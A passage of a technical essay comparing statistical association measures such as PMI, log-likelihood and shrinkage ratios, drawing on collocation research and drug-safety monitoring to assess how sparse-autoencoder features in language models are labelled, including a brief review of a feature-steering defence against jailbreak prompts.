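Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, derives this from older results on entropy and connects it to the significance test. If two variables are unrelated, 2N times the estimate follows a chi-squared distribution in large samples, with mean (r − 1)(c − 1). Bâ's example is an insurance table of three age groups and four levels of claim severity, with a true mutual information of 0.0097 nats. With 100 policyholders, the bias is 0.03 nats, about three times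 the true value.

For yes-or-no labels and a million excerpts, the bias is negligible. It adds 1 to G² for most labels, and subtracting the same amount from every score doesn't change the ranking.

The bias can change the ranking when some labels make finer predictions than others. Suppose we divide a feature's activation into 11 equally common levels and test labels on 1,000 inputs. A yes-or-no label gives a 2-by-11 table, with a bias of 0.005 nats. A label that predicts one of the 11 levels for each input gives an 11-by-11 table, with a bias of 0.05 nats. If the yes-or-no label has a true mutual information of 0.03 nats and the detailed label has none, their estimates will average 0.035 and 0.05 nats, so the uninformative label usually ranks higher. *A Framework to Adjust Dependency Measure Estimates for Chance* (Romano, Vinh and colleagues, 2015) describes the general problem that chance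 inflates estimates of dependence more for variables with more categories.

Subtracting the bias corrects the average but not the spread. Steck (2012), in *Ranking by Dependence*, points out that estimates for unrelated variables also vary more when the table has more cells. In the example, the standard deviation is about 0.007 nats for worthless detailed labels and 0.002 for worthless yes-or-no labels. The best of many worthless labels will therefore tend to be a detailed one, even after the subtraction. Steck proposes the score

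√(2N × estimate) − √d

where d is (r − 1)(c − 1) if every cell has some data. With the average estimates above, the useful label scores 5.2 and the worthless one scores 0.

These corrections need a reasonably full table, which rare features and rare labels do not provide. For an unrelated label that is true on only one of the million excerpts, the average G² is about 0.016, so subtracting 1 would be a large overcorrection. With many categories the error can be much worse. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) applied the standard subtraction to tables from neural networks. In well-filled tables the correction averaged 0.11 bits, less than the variation between training runs. In the sparsest group it averaged 3.7 bits and produced impossible negative values, as low as −3.2 bits. The uncorrected estimates in that group varied by only 0.025 bits between runs, so repeating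 the experiment would not have revealed the problem.

### Another meaning of "frequency bias"

Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting and Steering LLMs with Mutual Information-based Explanations on Sparse Autoencoders*, choose labels with an objective based on average mutual information. They aim to correct what they call a frequency bias in labels drawn from the text that activates a feature most strongly. They found that such text often repeats a phrase. The strongest examples for one feature all ended in "again", and a language model summarised them as "Repetition of the word 'again' in various contexts".

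Wu and colleagues base their explanation on a simple model of writing, in which a text has a topic, represented by a vector that shifts slightly at random before each word. A word's probability depends on how well its own vector matches the current topic. They expand the probability of the whole text into one part for the starting topic, which all the words share, and another for the shifts, one per word. They identify the shifts with "linguistic patterns", so a text of 200 words has 200 patterns but only one topic. Sparse autoencoders are trained on each word separately, with nothing to make them isolate the shared topic, so a single feature may encode both the topic and the patterns. Because the patterns are far more common, they crowd the topic out of the feature's strongest examples.

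The weak step in the argument is equating a shift with a recurring phrase or a grammatical form. In the model, a shift is a small random change of topic, and nothing in the algebra makes it either of those things. The argument also doesn't show that a feature labelled with a repeated word has the wrong label, since some features do detect words. *SAEVerbalizer* describes one that consistently fires most strongly on "forever" and another that fires on words beginning with "gu", such as "guarana" and "gucci". Neuronpedia, a public website of features and their descriptions, labelled the first feature "lasting, enduring, eternal states". That label came from strongly activating text, and it was wrong because it described a topic instead of the word.

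*SAEExplainer* (2026) reports similar errors. Neuronpedia labeled one feature as web development instructions, but texts written to fit this label didn't activate it at all. The better label was the programming language Dart. Another feature responded to the word "Hates" in film titles but was labeled "third-person singular verbs". Both papers chose these cases to show the advantages of their own methods, so the cases don't show how common each kind of error is. But they do show that strongly activating text can also lead to labels that are too abstract.

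In research on collocations, frequency bias is a property of how a score treats the counts. PMI ranks rare combinations too high, and G² favours common ones. Wu and colleagues use the term to mean that one kind of pattern is more common than another in the examples from which a label is drawn. A remedy for one bias need not help with the other. For instance, replacing PMI with G² would not help if all the examples contain "again".

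### Choosing words by dot products

Wu and colleagues replace the examples with a fixed vocabulary. They look for the set of words that has the highest mutual information with what the feature encodes, and after some simplifying assumptions each word contributes

p(word | feature) × log p(feature | word)

to the score of the set. They estimate both probabilities without counting anything. Each feature of a sparse autoencoder has a direction in the model's internal space, and each word has an output embedding, the vector that the model uses to decide how probable the word is as the next one. The dot product of the two vectors measures how well they match. Taking exponentials and dividing by the sum over the vocabulary gives p(word | feature). Dividing by the sum over all features gives p(feature | word), so a word that matches every feature equally well gets a low value, much as in CLIP-Dissect.

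Taken literally, the formula ranks words badly. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so no word can contribute more than zero, and a word with a tiny p(word | feature) contributes close to zero. Suppose "dose" has a probability of 0.05 given the feature, and the feature has a probability of 0.2 given "dose". Then "dose" contributes −0.08. An irrelevant word with both probabilities at 0.00001 contributes −0.0001, so it ranks above "dose".

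The derivation treats the overall probability of the feature as a constant and drops it. This would be harmless if the probabilities of the chosen words always added up to 1, but the method calculates them over the whole vocabulary. Restoring the term gives p(word | feature) × PMI, which is positive for "dose" and slightly negative for the irrelevant word. Many published word lists are coherent (one on gardening begins with "flower" and "hybrid"), so the software probably does not apply the formula literally.

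With the missing term restored, the score has the same form as the top-left cell of average mutual information and also favors frequent words. It doesn't use counts, so a surname can't be chosen just because it happened to appear in one excerpt. But the method also doesn't check whether the feature is active on text that contains the chosen words.

In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) tested a closely related method. They gave a language model the 50 words that a feature's direction promotes most and the 50 it suppresses most, and had it describe the feature. To test whether the description predicted the feature's activity, they had another model write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. A description passed if the sentences meant to activate the feature had the higher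 average activation. For neurons in Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, 71 percent of the descriptions based on promoted and suppressed words passed, compared with 86 percent of those based on strongly activating text.

The order was reversed in a test of how a feature affects what the model writes. A judge saw three sets of texts, one of them written by Gemma-2 2B with the feature amplified, and used the description to pick out that set. The judge chose correctly for 57 percent of the descriptions from words and 49 percent of those from activating text, compared with 33 percent for guessing. Comparing a feature's direction with output embeddings therefore seems to tell us more about what the feature does than about when it is active.

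### Were two thirds of the features explained?

Wu and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features on layer 8 of the 32-layer language model Mistral-7B-Instruct. Their method chose ten words for each feature. The two baselines each used the five text spans that activated the feature most strongly in a validation set of 12 million tokens (words or pieces of words). One baseline, N2G, also masked the words in each span that contributed little to its activation. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, summarised the words or spans, then judged in a separate session whether they represented the summary well. A feature counted as explained if the verdict was "yes" or "probably".

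| Method | Explained, of features active in the validation text | Explained, of all features |
|---|---|---|
| Word list from mutual information | 67.4% | 67.0% |
| Strongly activating text | 59.2% | 23.2% |
| N2G | 38.8% | 15.1% |

The word lists' large advantage over all features comes partly from features that never fired on the validation text, which the baselines could not label. Dividing 23.2 by 59.2 gives 0.39, and so does dividing 15.1 by 38.8, so about 39 percent of the features must have fired and 61 percent never did. To reach 67.0 percent overall, the word lists must have "explained" about 67 percent of the features that never fired, almost the same rate as for those that did.

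The most likely reason is that the judge was given only ten words and a summary of them, without any activations, so it could only assess whether the list was coherent. This is an inference from the published percentages and the judge's instructions, but it also explains some generous verdicts. One list, "commonly; impact; cater; widely; normally; gallery; judge; pros; independent; accurately", received the highest rating for the summary "Art evaluation and critique". Wu and colleagues report no score for randomly drawn words, which would show how much of the 67 percent is due to the judge's leniency. The smaller gap, 67.4 against 59.2 percent, has the same weakness, and the judge assessed word lists in one case and spans of text in the other.

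A feature that never fires on one set of texts could still be meaningful. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 features of Gemma-2 2B that had seemed permanently inactive. They built prompts from the words each feature promoted or suppressed and from descriptions based on those words. These prompts activated 62 percent of the features in the model's residual stream, the vector that each layer reads and updates, but only 9 percent of those in its MLP layers, which process each token separately. In 73 percent of the successes, the prompt was only the start-of-text marker and one sampled token. A word list can therefore lead to inputs that activate a silent feature, but the inputs must be run through the model to confirm that they do.

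### Steering as evidence for the labels

Wu and colleagues could reply that their labels are meant for controlling a model, and that they work for this. They had GPT-4o-mini pick out safety-related features from the labels, and it selected 141. They added the average direction of these features to the steered model's activations while it answered jailbreak prompts, which are requests designed to get around its safety training. The share of successful attacks fell from 81.6 to 73.2 percent. The share was 83.0 percent when they chose features using labels from strongly activating text, and 80.6 percent when they used N2G labels. NeurIPS later listed *Interpreting and Steering LLMs with Mutual Information-based Explanations on Sparse Autoencoders* with an unchanged abstract, which presents this defence as a main result.

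The comparison between labelling methods is evidence that the word lists identify something useful. But a prompt reminding the model to answer responsibly reduced the success rate to 73.0 percent and lowered helpfulness less than steering did (from 6.5 to 6.3 on a ten-point scale, compared with 6.0 for steering). The effect of steering also depended on the layer, and at layers 16 and 24 the same procedure gave success rates of 83.6 and 82.6 percent, both higher than with no defence. Suppressing 48 features labelled as harmful hardly helped, with a success rate of 81.0 percent.

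Even a large effect would be little evidence that any individual label is correct. The intervention averages 141 directions, so it could work even if many of the labels were wrong, as long as enough of the features made the model more cautious. It also tests how the features affect the output, while a person who reads a label next to an active feature wants to know what in the input activated it. What activates a feature can differ from what the feature does to the output. *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* compared 90 sparse autoencoders on three language models and found only a weak association between how interpretable their features were and how well they worked for steering.

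## What comparisons of association measures found

A score's formula shows which errors it can make. To find out how often it makes them on real text, researchers who study collocations compare the scores with human judgements. Their results differ on which measure is best, and even on whether PMI is among the best or the worst.

### How researchers test a measure

A test starts with a list of candidates, such as all adjacent adjective-noun pairs in a corpus. People mark the candidates that are collocations, and researchers sort the list by each measure's score, from highest to lowest. Precision and recall now describe this list rather than a single label. Precision at a given rank is the share of candidates down to that rank that people marked, and recall is the share of all marked candidates found by that rank. Researchers plot both at every rank, and a good measure keeps precision high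 far down the list. A random order has about the same precision at every rank, equal to the share of collocations among all candidates.

Many early tests covered only the 50 or 100 highest-ranked candidates for each measure, usually judged by the paper's author. Brigitte Krenn argued in 2000 that people should instead mark collocations in the full candidate data. Evert and Krenn did this a year later in *Methods for the Qualitative Evaluation of Lexical Association Measures*. They objected that a measure can do well on a short list by luck, and that a short list can't show how many collocations the measure missed.

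### German adjectives and nouns

Evert and Krenn extracted 11,087 different adjective-noun pairs from a small corpus of German law texts. They set aside the pairs that occurred only once, which left 4,652. Two annotators independently marked the pairs they considered typical combinations, including idioms such as "hohe See" (the high seas), legal terms such as "üble Nachrede" (slander) and names such as "Rotes Kreuz" (Red Cross). The 737 pairs (15.8 percent) that at least one annotator marked counted as collocations.

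The researchers compared PMI, log-likelihood, chi-squared, plain frequency and the t-test. Plain frequency is just the number of times the two words occur together. The t-test divides the excess over the expected count by an estimate of its random variation:

t = (observed − expected) / √observed

| Measure | Collocations in the top 100 | Collocations in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 65% | 42.8% |
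| t-test | 57% | 42.0% |
| Frequency | 51% | 41.2% |
| Chi-squared | 36% | 34.0% |
| PMI | 23% | 23.0% |

Every measure does better than a random order, but the top 100 candidates ranked by PMI contain fewer than half as many collocations as the top 100 ranked by raw frequency. The gap between log-likelihood and the t-test may be due to chance, since Evert and Krenn found no significant difference between them.

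For most measures, precision fell steeply down the list, as it should when the best candidates come first. For PMI, precision stayed almost level, so a pair near the top of the list was hardly more likely to be a collocation than one several hundred places lower.

The order of the leading measures changed on a second set of candidates. This set had 14,654 combinations of a preposition, a noun and a verb from a German newspaper, such as "zur Verfügung stellen" (make available). Only 6.4 percent were collocations. The t-test did best, and plain frequency did at least as well as log-likelihood. PMI and chi-squared again found the fewest collocations in the first 40 percent of the list.

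### Why PMI did badly

Evert and Krenn tested whether PMI catches up with the other measures when all the candidates are frequent, as it should if its weakness is that it overrates rare pairs. They split the adjective-noun pairs into 1,280 frequent ones and 3,372 rarer ones. Among the frequent pairs, PMI still ranked last, behind log-likelihood, the t-test, chi-squared and frequency, and it caught up with frequency only halfway down the list. Among the rarer pairs, the measures hardly differed, except that frequency did worse than the rest.

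Their explanation is that frequent pairs are much more likely than rare ones to be collocations. On the rarer pairs, the best measures reached a precision a little above 30 percent, at most three times what random selection would give. This implies that roughly 10 percent of the rarer pairs were collocations, so roughly 31 percent of the frequent ones must have been. Picking 100 frequent pairs at random would then have produced about 31 collocations, more than the 23 in PMI's top 100. Log-likelihood benefits because it ranks frequent pairs first, while PMI ranks rare pairs first, and few of those are collocations.

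This can't be the whole explanation, because PMI also came last among the frequent pairs. But those pairs still differed in frequency, so the same effect may have occurred among them to a lesser degree.

Collocations were even rarer among the pairs that occurred only once. Evert and Krenn examined a random sample of 965 of these pairs and found 31 collocations, or 3.2 percent. They calculated, with 99 percent confidence, that all 6,435 one-off pairs contained at most 320 collocations. This is consistent with Moore's finding that about 96 percent of one-off pairs of English and French words were not due to chance, because the words in an ordinary phrase can occur together for a reason without forming a collocation.

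In the newspaper data, only 6 of 983 sampled combinations that occurred once or twice were collocations. Because there were 279,880 such combinations, they could have included as many as 4,200 collocations, over four times the number among the more frequent combinations. None of the measures was useful for finding them. Even among the 10,000 highest-ranked rare combinations, the best measure's precision was well below the 6.4 percent that a random order gives for the more frequent combinations. Evert and Krenn therefore questioned the common view that log-likelihood's strength is handling rare data.

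### Czech tests in which PMI did well

Pecina reached nearly the opposite result in the 2005 study of 84 methods, where PMI was the best single method. The candidates were 8,904 Czech word pairs that were linked by grammar and occurred more than five times, and 29.75 percent of them were collocations. PMI's precision was 85.5 percent at 30 percent recall and still 62.5 percent at 90 percent recall.

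*Lexical association measures and collocation extraction* (Pecina, 2009) reports a larger test, in which three linguists marked 12,232 Czech pairs, again excluding those seen five times or fewer. A pair counted as a collocation only if all three agreed, and 21 percent of the pairs did. Pecina scored each of 82 measures by its average precision over recall levels from 10 to 90 percent. The best measure, which compares the words that surround a pair with those that surround its parts, scored 66.8 percent. Several others did not differ significantly from it, including PMI, chi-squared and the z-score, another test of the excess over the expected count. The t-test, one of the best measures in the German study, scored 24.9 percent, slightly above the 21 percent expected from a random order.

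Pecina also counted nearly the same set of adjacent word pairs in two corpora, one about 150 times the size of the other. With the larger corpus, PMI rose to 79.7 percent, level with the best measure. Some other measures didn't improve, or got worse, so whether better counts help depends on the formula.

Combining measures helped more than choosing between them. A small neural network that used all 82 scores reached 80.9 percent on the 12,232 pairs, and a version with 13 of the scores did about as well. In the 2005 study, a weighted combination of 17 scores and grammatical attributes raised precision at 90 percent recall from PMI's 62.5 percent to 84.5 percent. Combination works because the measures make partly independent errors. It requires examples that people have already marked, but about 1,300 marked pairs were enough for the network to reach 95 percent of its full performance.

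### The strength of plain frequency

Wermter and Hahn (2006), in *You Can't Beat Frequency (Unless You Use Linguistic Knowledge)*, tested whether statistical measures identify collocations better than frequency counts do. They took 8,644 German preposition-noun-verb combinations that each occurred at least ten times in 114 million words of newspaper text, and sorted them by frequency. They then checked whether another measure moved collocations up from the bottom half of the list and other combinations down from the top half.

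The t-test made little difference. It promoted 11 percent of the 275 collocations in the bottom half and demoted 10 percent of the 3,417 non-collocations in the top half. Another measure uses the linguistic knowledge that people either rarely insert extra words into a collocation or insert the same ones each time. It promoted 56 percent of those collocations and demoted 32 percent of those non-collocations. Results were similar for 31,017 three-word candidate medical terms.

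Wermter and Hahn tested only the t-test, because it had done best in earlier comparisons, and treated it as representative of statistical measures in general. Its formula suggests that it is unusually close to frequency. When the expected count is much smaller than the observed count, t is close to the square root of the observed count, so it ranks candidates in almost the same order as frequency does. The similarity to frequency is therefore mostly a property of this formula. PMI orders candidates very differently, although in Evert and Krenn's German data the difference made its results worse.

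### Three languages and a narrower definition

*A comparison of statistical association measures for identifying dependency-based collocations* (Garcia, García-Salido and Alonso-Ramos, 2019) tested twelve measures in English, Portuguese and Spanish. Experts reviewed about 12,500 combinations and marked about 11 percent as collocations. The combinations were verbs with their objects, adjectives with nouns, and nominal compounds. The counts came from corpora of about 100 million words for each language.

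The table summarizes the results in two ways, both averaged over languages and kinds of combination. The first is the area under the precision-recall curve. The second is the mean precision over recall levels from 10 to 90 percent, as Pecina calculated it. Dice is twice the number of times two words occur together, divided by the sum of their separate counts.

| Measure | Area under the curve | Average precision, 10–90% recall |
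|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 0.259 | 0.240 |
| t-test | 0.243 | 0.206 |
| Log-likelihood | 0.238 | 0.192 |
| Dice | 0.174 | 0.243 |
| PMI | 0.096 | 0.158 |

A random order would have an area of about 0.11, so PMI was no better than chance by area. Dice ranked eighth of the twelve measures by area but first by average precision. A researcher who reported only one summary could have recommended either frequency or Dice, depending on the summary.

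All these scores are far below Pecina's, and Garcia and colleagues attribute much of the gap to a different definition. They define a collocation as a pair in which the speaker chooses one word freely and that word restricts the choice of the other, as "breath" does in "deep breath". They exclude idioms and technical terms, which Pecina includes along with the names of people and places. PMI tends to rank names and rare technical terms highly, so excluding them probably removes many of its correct answers.

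Frequency did well partly because the candidates had already passed a grammatical filter. Without one, a frequency list would begin with pairs of grammatical words such as "of the". Of the ten most frequent verb-object pairs in each corpus, 80 percent were collocations, though "do a thing" and "find a way" also ranked high. Only 10 percent of the most frequent compounds were collocations.

### Two families of measures

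Measures with similar precision can still find different collocations. *A Comparative Study of Collocation Extraction Methods* (Gu, Pan and Liu, 2021) applied sixteen measures to 44 million words of the People's Daily, a Chinese newspaper. The top 2,000 pairs from each measure gave 11,497 different pairs, and the researchers checked by hand which were collocations. Precision ranged from 70 to 89 percent. This is higher than in the other studies, partly because the definition of a collocation was broad enough to include combinations of a grammatical word with another word.

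The measures fell into two groups whose lists hardly overlapped. Log-likelihood, the t-test and local mutual information, which multiplies PMI by the number of joint occurrences, mostly selected frequent pairs. PMI, Dice, chi-squared, the z-score and the odds ratio mostly selected rarer ones, including many place names. MI³, which is Daille's PMI^k with k = 3, shared pairs with both groups and had the highest precision, at 89 percent.

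Su, Gu and Liu (2024), in *Association measures for collocation extraction*, found much the same division among sixteen measures. They merged the top candidates of all the measures and checked them automatically against online dictionaries. PMI, Dice and the z-score were better at finding low-frequency collocations in fairly short lists. The t-test, log-likelihood and local mutual information were better at finding high-frequency ones, and most measures of this kind outperformed the others as the lists grew longer.

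This result need not contradict Evert and Krenn's finding that PMI was no better than other measures on rare pairs, because the two tests measured different things. Evert and Krenn compared how well each measure sorted the same rare pairs. Su and colleagues applied each measure to pairs of all frequencies, so a measure that selects rare pairs will naturally find more of the rare collocations.

MI³ and log-likelihood have the most consistent record. A 2022 comparison of seven measures found these two consistently ahead across three types of collocation, five genres and seven corpora of different sizes, but concluded that no single measure may be adequate for every type, genre and size. *Using Fisher's Exact Test to Evaluate Association Measures for N-grams* (2021) also reports good results for MI³ and a simple form of log-likelihood. However, its standard of correctness was a significance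 test instead of human judgement, and log-likelihood is itself a statistic for testing significance, so its success is unsurprising.

### Why the rankings disagree

PMI ranked first in some studies, last in others and in between in the rest, and the studies differ in too many ways for a single cause to explain this. Pecina's frequency cut-off removed the rarest pairs, on which PMI makes its worst errors. But PMI still did poorly in Evert and Krenn's data when the test was restricted to frequent pairs. Garcia and colleagues used no cut-off, and in their data more frequent combinations were more likely to be collocations, which also puts PMI at a disadvantage. The mix of candidates may also matter. Pecina included many grammatical patterns, so free combinations of common words could rank high by frequency or the t-test, while Evert and Krenn tested one pattern at a time.

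The definition of a correct answer probably matters most. In *E-VIEW-Alation*, Evert, Uhrig and colleagues (2017) tested measures against two English collocation dictionaries and found that the best measure depended strongly on which dictionary they used. Pecina's three linguists agreed only moderately on what was a collocation, scoring 0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Requiring all three to agree excludes many pairs that would count under Evert and Krenn's rule, which required only one annotator's approval.

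These studies therefore support preferring log-likelihood or MI³ when nothing else is known about the task, and distrusting plain PMI whenever the candidates include rare ones. They don't establish a general ranking of measures. There is stronger evidence for combining several scores than for using any single one, at least where annotated examples are available.

### What carries over to feature labels

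Feature labels can be scored from the same kind of table of counts as word pairs, and rare events cause the same problem for both. The measures from these studies rank the four labels for the example feature in the following orders.

| Measure | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency, t-test | "medicine" | "drug dosages" | "insulin dosages" | surname |
| Log-likelihood, MI³ | "drug dosages" | "medicine" | "insulin dosages" | surname |
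| Chi-squared, z-score, Dice | "drug dosages" | "insulin dosages" | "medicine" | surname |
| PMI | surname | "insulin dosages" | "drug dosages" | "medicine" |

Log-likelihood and the t-test, from one family, rank the common label "medicine" above the rare label "insulin dosages", while Dice, the z-score and PMI, from the other, rank "insulin dosages" higher. For this one feature, all the measures except frequency, the t-test and PMI give the highest score to the label a careful reader would choose.

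Plain frequency works well for word pairs but not for feature labels. For a given feature, sorting labels by frequency is the same as sorting them by recall, so a label as uninformative as "text" would rank first for every feature in a language model. Linguists avoid the equivalent problem by discarding word pairs with grammatical patterns that don't form collocations. Candidate labels usually have no such filter, and one would be hard to design because "text" and "drug dosages" are both ordinary noun phrases.

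A larger difference is what makes an answer correct. Collocations are a matter of convention. "Red Cross" belongs in a dictionary because speakers treat it as a unit, and annotators settle doubtful cases by vote. A label is correct to the extent that it predicts when the feature is active. People may disagree about whether an excerpt concerns drug dosages, but once they have decided, they can check the prediction against the network's activations. A measure can therefore do well at one task and badly at the other. PMI is good at finding names, which helped it in Pecina's tests, but a surname that predicts one active excerpt out of 1,000 is still a bad label.

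Unlike most word pairs, labels also overlap in meaning. "Insulin dosages", "drug dosages" and "medicine" describe nested sets of texts, and a method that gives one label per feature has to choose between them. Collocation tests rarely include such choices, because accepting "Red Cross" as a collocation is no reason to reject "high seas". They therefore provide almost no evidence about whether a measure picks the right level of generality. The tests on neurons by Oikarinen and colleagues are better evidence here.

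Errors at the top of the list also matter more in feature labelling than in lexicography. A lexicographer can read 500 candidates and discard the bad ones, so a measure with 40 percent precision is useful. A labelling program keeps only the first candidate for each feature, and often nobody checks it. PMI's flat precision curve would be especially harmful here, because its first choice would be little more reliable than choices far down the list.

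Combining scores is a promising way to choose labels, but it is harder to do because training a combination requires features whose correct labels are known, such as those in a classifier's final layer. A combination fitted to such features may not suit hidden features.

Evert and Krenn's finding about rare candidates applies most directly to feature labels. They found from a sample that only 3.2 percent of pairs that occurred once were collocations. For labels, part of the finding follows from arithmetic, because a label much rarer than the feature's activity must miss most of that activity. For example, a label that is true on 100 excerpts cannot have a recall above 0.10 for a feature that is active on 1,000. A rare label can cover a feature well only if the feature is about as rare, and then there are few active inputs from which to estimate any score.

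## Corrections for rare events and what each one repairs

PMI misranks labels in two ways on the example feature. It ranks the surname first because a single match gives a perfect estimated precision, and with more data it would still rank "insulin dosages" above "drug dosages". Linguists often describe both problems as a bias towards rare words. They have proposed many corrections, but most fix only one of the two.

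A larger sample shows which one. The table gives each label's score in the million excerpts. The last column gives the label that would rank first in 100 million excerpts if the surname had no further matches and all other counts grew in proportion.

| Score | "drug dosages" | "medicine" | "insulin dosages" | Surname | First now | First with 100 times the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMI | 9.38 | 5.57 | 9.81 | 9.97 | surname | "insulin dosages" |
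| PMI, at least five hits | 9.38 | 5.57 | 9.81 | excluded | "insulin dosages" | "insulin dosages" |
| Pantel and Lin's discount | 9.36 | 5.56 | 9.61 | 2.49 | "insulin dosages" | "insulin dosages" |
| Adding one half | 8.88 | 5.53 | 7.24 | 1.58 | "drug dosages" | "insulin dosages" |
| Normalised PMI | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.50 | "drug dosages" | "drug dosages" |
| Context smoothing, less a constant | 6.96 | 4.16 | 6.49 | 4.98 | "drug dosages" | "drug dosages" |

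### Minimum counts and discounts

The simplest correction is to ignore any label with fewer than five hits, much as Church and Hanks ignored rare word pairs. This removes the surname but doesn't change the other scores, so "insulin dosages" ranks first.

A minimum count filters out nearly all coincidences if the excerpts are independent. An unrelated label that is true on 100 excerpts has an expected count of 0.1, and the probability that it gets five or more hits by chance is less than one in ten million. But a minimum count does not filter out the surname of the clinical report's author, which appears in all 20 of the report's excerpts and so has 20 hits.

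A cut-off also discards a lot of good evidence. In Moore's English and French text, about 19.5 million word pairs occurred together more often than expected by chance. Of these, 88 percent occurred together five times or fewer, and 62 percent only once. Few of the pairs whose words each occurred only once were due to chance. For feature labels, the loss is greatest when the feature is rare. A feature with four active inputs could never get a label if the cut-off were higher than four.

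Pantel and Lin (2002), in *Discovering Word Senses from Text*, used a gradual penalty instead. They wanted to group words by meaning, and described each word by its PMI with the grammatical contexts in which it appeared. To keep rare words and contexts from dominating, they multiplied each PMI by

hits / (hits + 1) × m / (m + 1)

For a feature label, m is the number of inputs on which the label is true or the number on which the feature is active, whichever is smaller. Both fractions are 1/2 for the surname, so it keeps a quarter of its PMI. "Insulin dosages" keeps 98 percent and still scores higher than "drug dosages".

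The discount lowers the score of a coincidental label but doesn't rule it out. Suppose the best sensible candidate is vague, true on 5 percent of all excerpts and 20 percent of the active ones. Its PMI is 2 bits, which the discount barely changes, so the surname would still score higher, at 2.49. The discount on a perfect score also shrinks quickly as hits accumulate. The surname in the clinical report would score 9.04, a little below "drug dosages", and would score above it if the report had 32 excerpts instead of 20.

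### Adding one half, as in drug-safety monitoring

Researchers who monitor the safety of medicines have the same table of counts. They collect reports of suspected side effects, and for each drug and each reaction they compare the number of reports that mention both with the number expected by chance. Many pairs are rare, so the ratio is unstable. A common remedy adds one half to both counts:

score = log₂ [ (observed + 0.5) / (expected + 0.5) ]

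*Drug-associated hyperammonaemia* applies this formula to the World Health Organization's database to find drugs associated with high levels of ammonia in the blood. *Updated Insights on Cardiac and Vascular Risks of Proton Pump Inhibitors* applies it to American reports about a class of stomach medicines. Both use it to reduce false alarms.

Adding one half to both the observed and expected counts limits the score that a few observations can produce. However small the expected count, one hit can score at most log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, and n hits can score at most log₂(2n + 1). This correction moves the surname from first place to last.

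The formula also has a Bayesian justification. Suppose the observed count follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare events, and its mean is the expected count multiplied by an unknown ratio. Before seeing any data, we assume that the ratio averages 1, meaning no association, and give this assumption the weight of half an expected hit (a gamma prior with shape and rate 0.5). After seeing the data, the average ratio is exactly (observed + 0.5) / (expected + 0.5). Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls each estimate towards 1, most strongly where there is little data.

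The same model gives a range of plausible ratios. *Drug-associated hyperammonaemia* counts an association as significant only if the lower limit of the 95 percent range, in bits, is above zero. For the four labels, the lower limits are 8.78 for "drug dosages", 6.92 for "insulin dosages", 5.44 for "medicine" and −2.2 for the surname. This rule rejects the surname and would reject any label with fewer than three hits.

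Norén and colleagues (2013), in *Shrinkage observed-to-expected ratios for robust and transparent large-scale pattern discovery*, prefer shrinkage to significance tests because a test combines the strength of an association with the amount of data behind it. The shrunken ratio still measures strength, and shrinkage removes only the part that the data cannot support.

The monitors use these scores to decide which pairs experts should examine. When an earlier Bayesian method was tested on the World Health Organization's database (*A Bayesian neural network method for adverse drug reaction signal generation*), 1,004 drug-reaction pairs passed the threshold. Of these, 307 involved potentially serious reactions, and 53 of the 307 involved new drugs. Twelve of the 53 were missing from the reference works the researchers checked. Unlike a drug-safety expert, who can accept both a general association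 and a more specific one, a labelling program has to choose between them, and the added halves do not help it choose.

### The right label for the wrong reason

Adding one half ranks "drug dosages" first, as a careful reader would, but it does so because the label has a larger expected count, not because it covers more of the feature's activity. The correction raises the expected count of "insulin dosages" from 0.1 to 0.6, which lowers its score by 2.6 bits, while "drug dosages" goes from 1.2 to 1.7 and loses 0.5 bits.

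The uncertainty in the data is much too small to justify this penalty. The 95 percent interval for the PMI of "insulin dosages" ran from 9.69 to 9.89 bits, so a million excerpts, if they are independent, are enough to show that it is a more precise label than "drug dosages". The rule lowers its score to 7.24 because a ratio of 900 is implausible under the initial assumption.

With 100 times the data, the expected counts are 10 and 120, and the added halves hardly matter. "Insulin dosages" then scores 9.74 and "drug dosages" 9.37. The order changes at about 13 million excerpts. Under this rule, collecting more text could alone change the feature's label from the right one to one that is too narrow.

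A correction for sampling error should shrink as the sample grows, because the error shrinks too. PMI's preference for narrow labels does not shrink with sample size, so this kind of correction cannot repair it and can at most hide it while the sample is small.

The size of the added constant also matters. "Drug dosages" comes first in the million excerpts only if the constant is above about 0.04. Turney and Littman (2003), in *Measuring Praise and Criticism*, varied a similar constant from 0.0001 to 10,000 in a program that used PMI to judge whether words are positive or negative. Accuracy was highest at about 0.1. The choice mattered more with a corpus of about 2 billion words than with one of about 100 billion, and it mattered a great deal with their smallest corpus. When data are scarce, they recommended choosing the constant by cross-validation, which tests each value on examples not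 used in fitting. For feature labels, this requires features whose correct labels are already known.

### Normalised PMI

Normalised PMI, which the linguist Gerlof Bouma proposed in 2009, divides PMI by its highest possible value for the observed number of hits:

normalised PMI = PMI / −log p(label, active)

Normalized PMI divides PMI by −log₂ of the probability that the label and the feature occur together. It is 1 if the label is true exactly when the feature is active, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if they never occur together. The surname label has the highest PMI but also the largest divisor, 19.93 bits, so its score is 0.50. "Drug dosages" has a divisor of 10.29 bits and scores 0.91.

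These values stay the same if every count grows in proportion, so "drug dosages" would remain first with any amount of data. The divisor causes this because it grows as recall falls. Starting from a perfect label for the example feature, halving recall lowers the score from 1 to 0.91, and halving precision lowers it to 0.90. Some preference for narrow labels remains when errors are larger. A label with perfect precision and a recall of 1/16 scores 0.71, while one with perfect recall and a precision of 1/16 scores 0.60.

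Role and Nadif write Daille's PMI², the version of PMI^k that weights recall and precision equally, as PMI minus −log p(label, active). Normalised PMI divides PMI by that same quantity, and both scores put the four labels in the same order. *A Re-examination of Lexical Association Measures* (2009) also recommends normalising PMI, for finding English verb phrases such as verb-particle combinations. It groups measures that always produce the same ranking, even if their formulas look different. Checking for such a match is useful before adopting a new correction, which may be a familiar score on a different scale.

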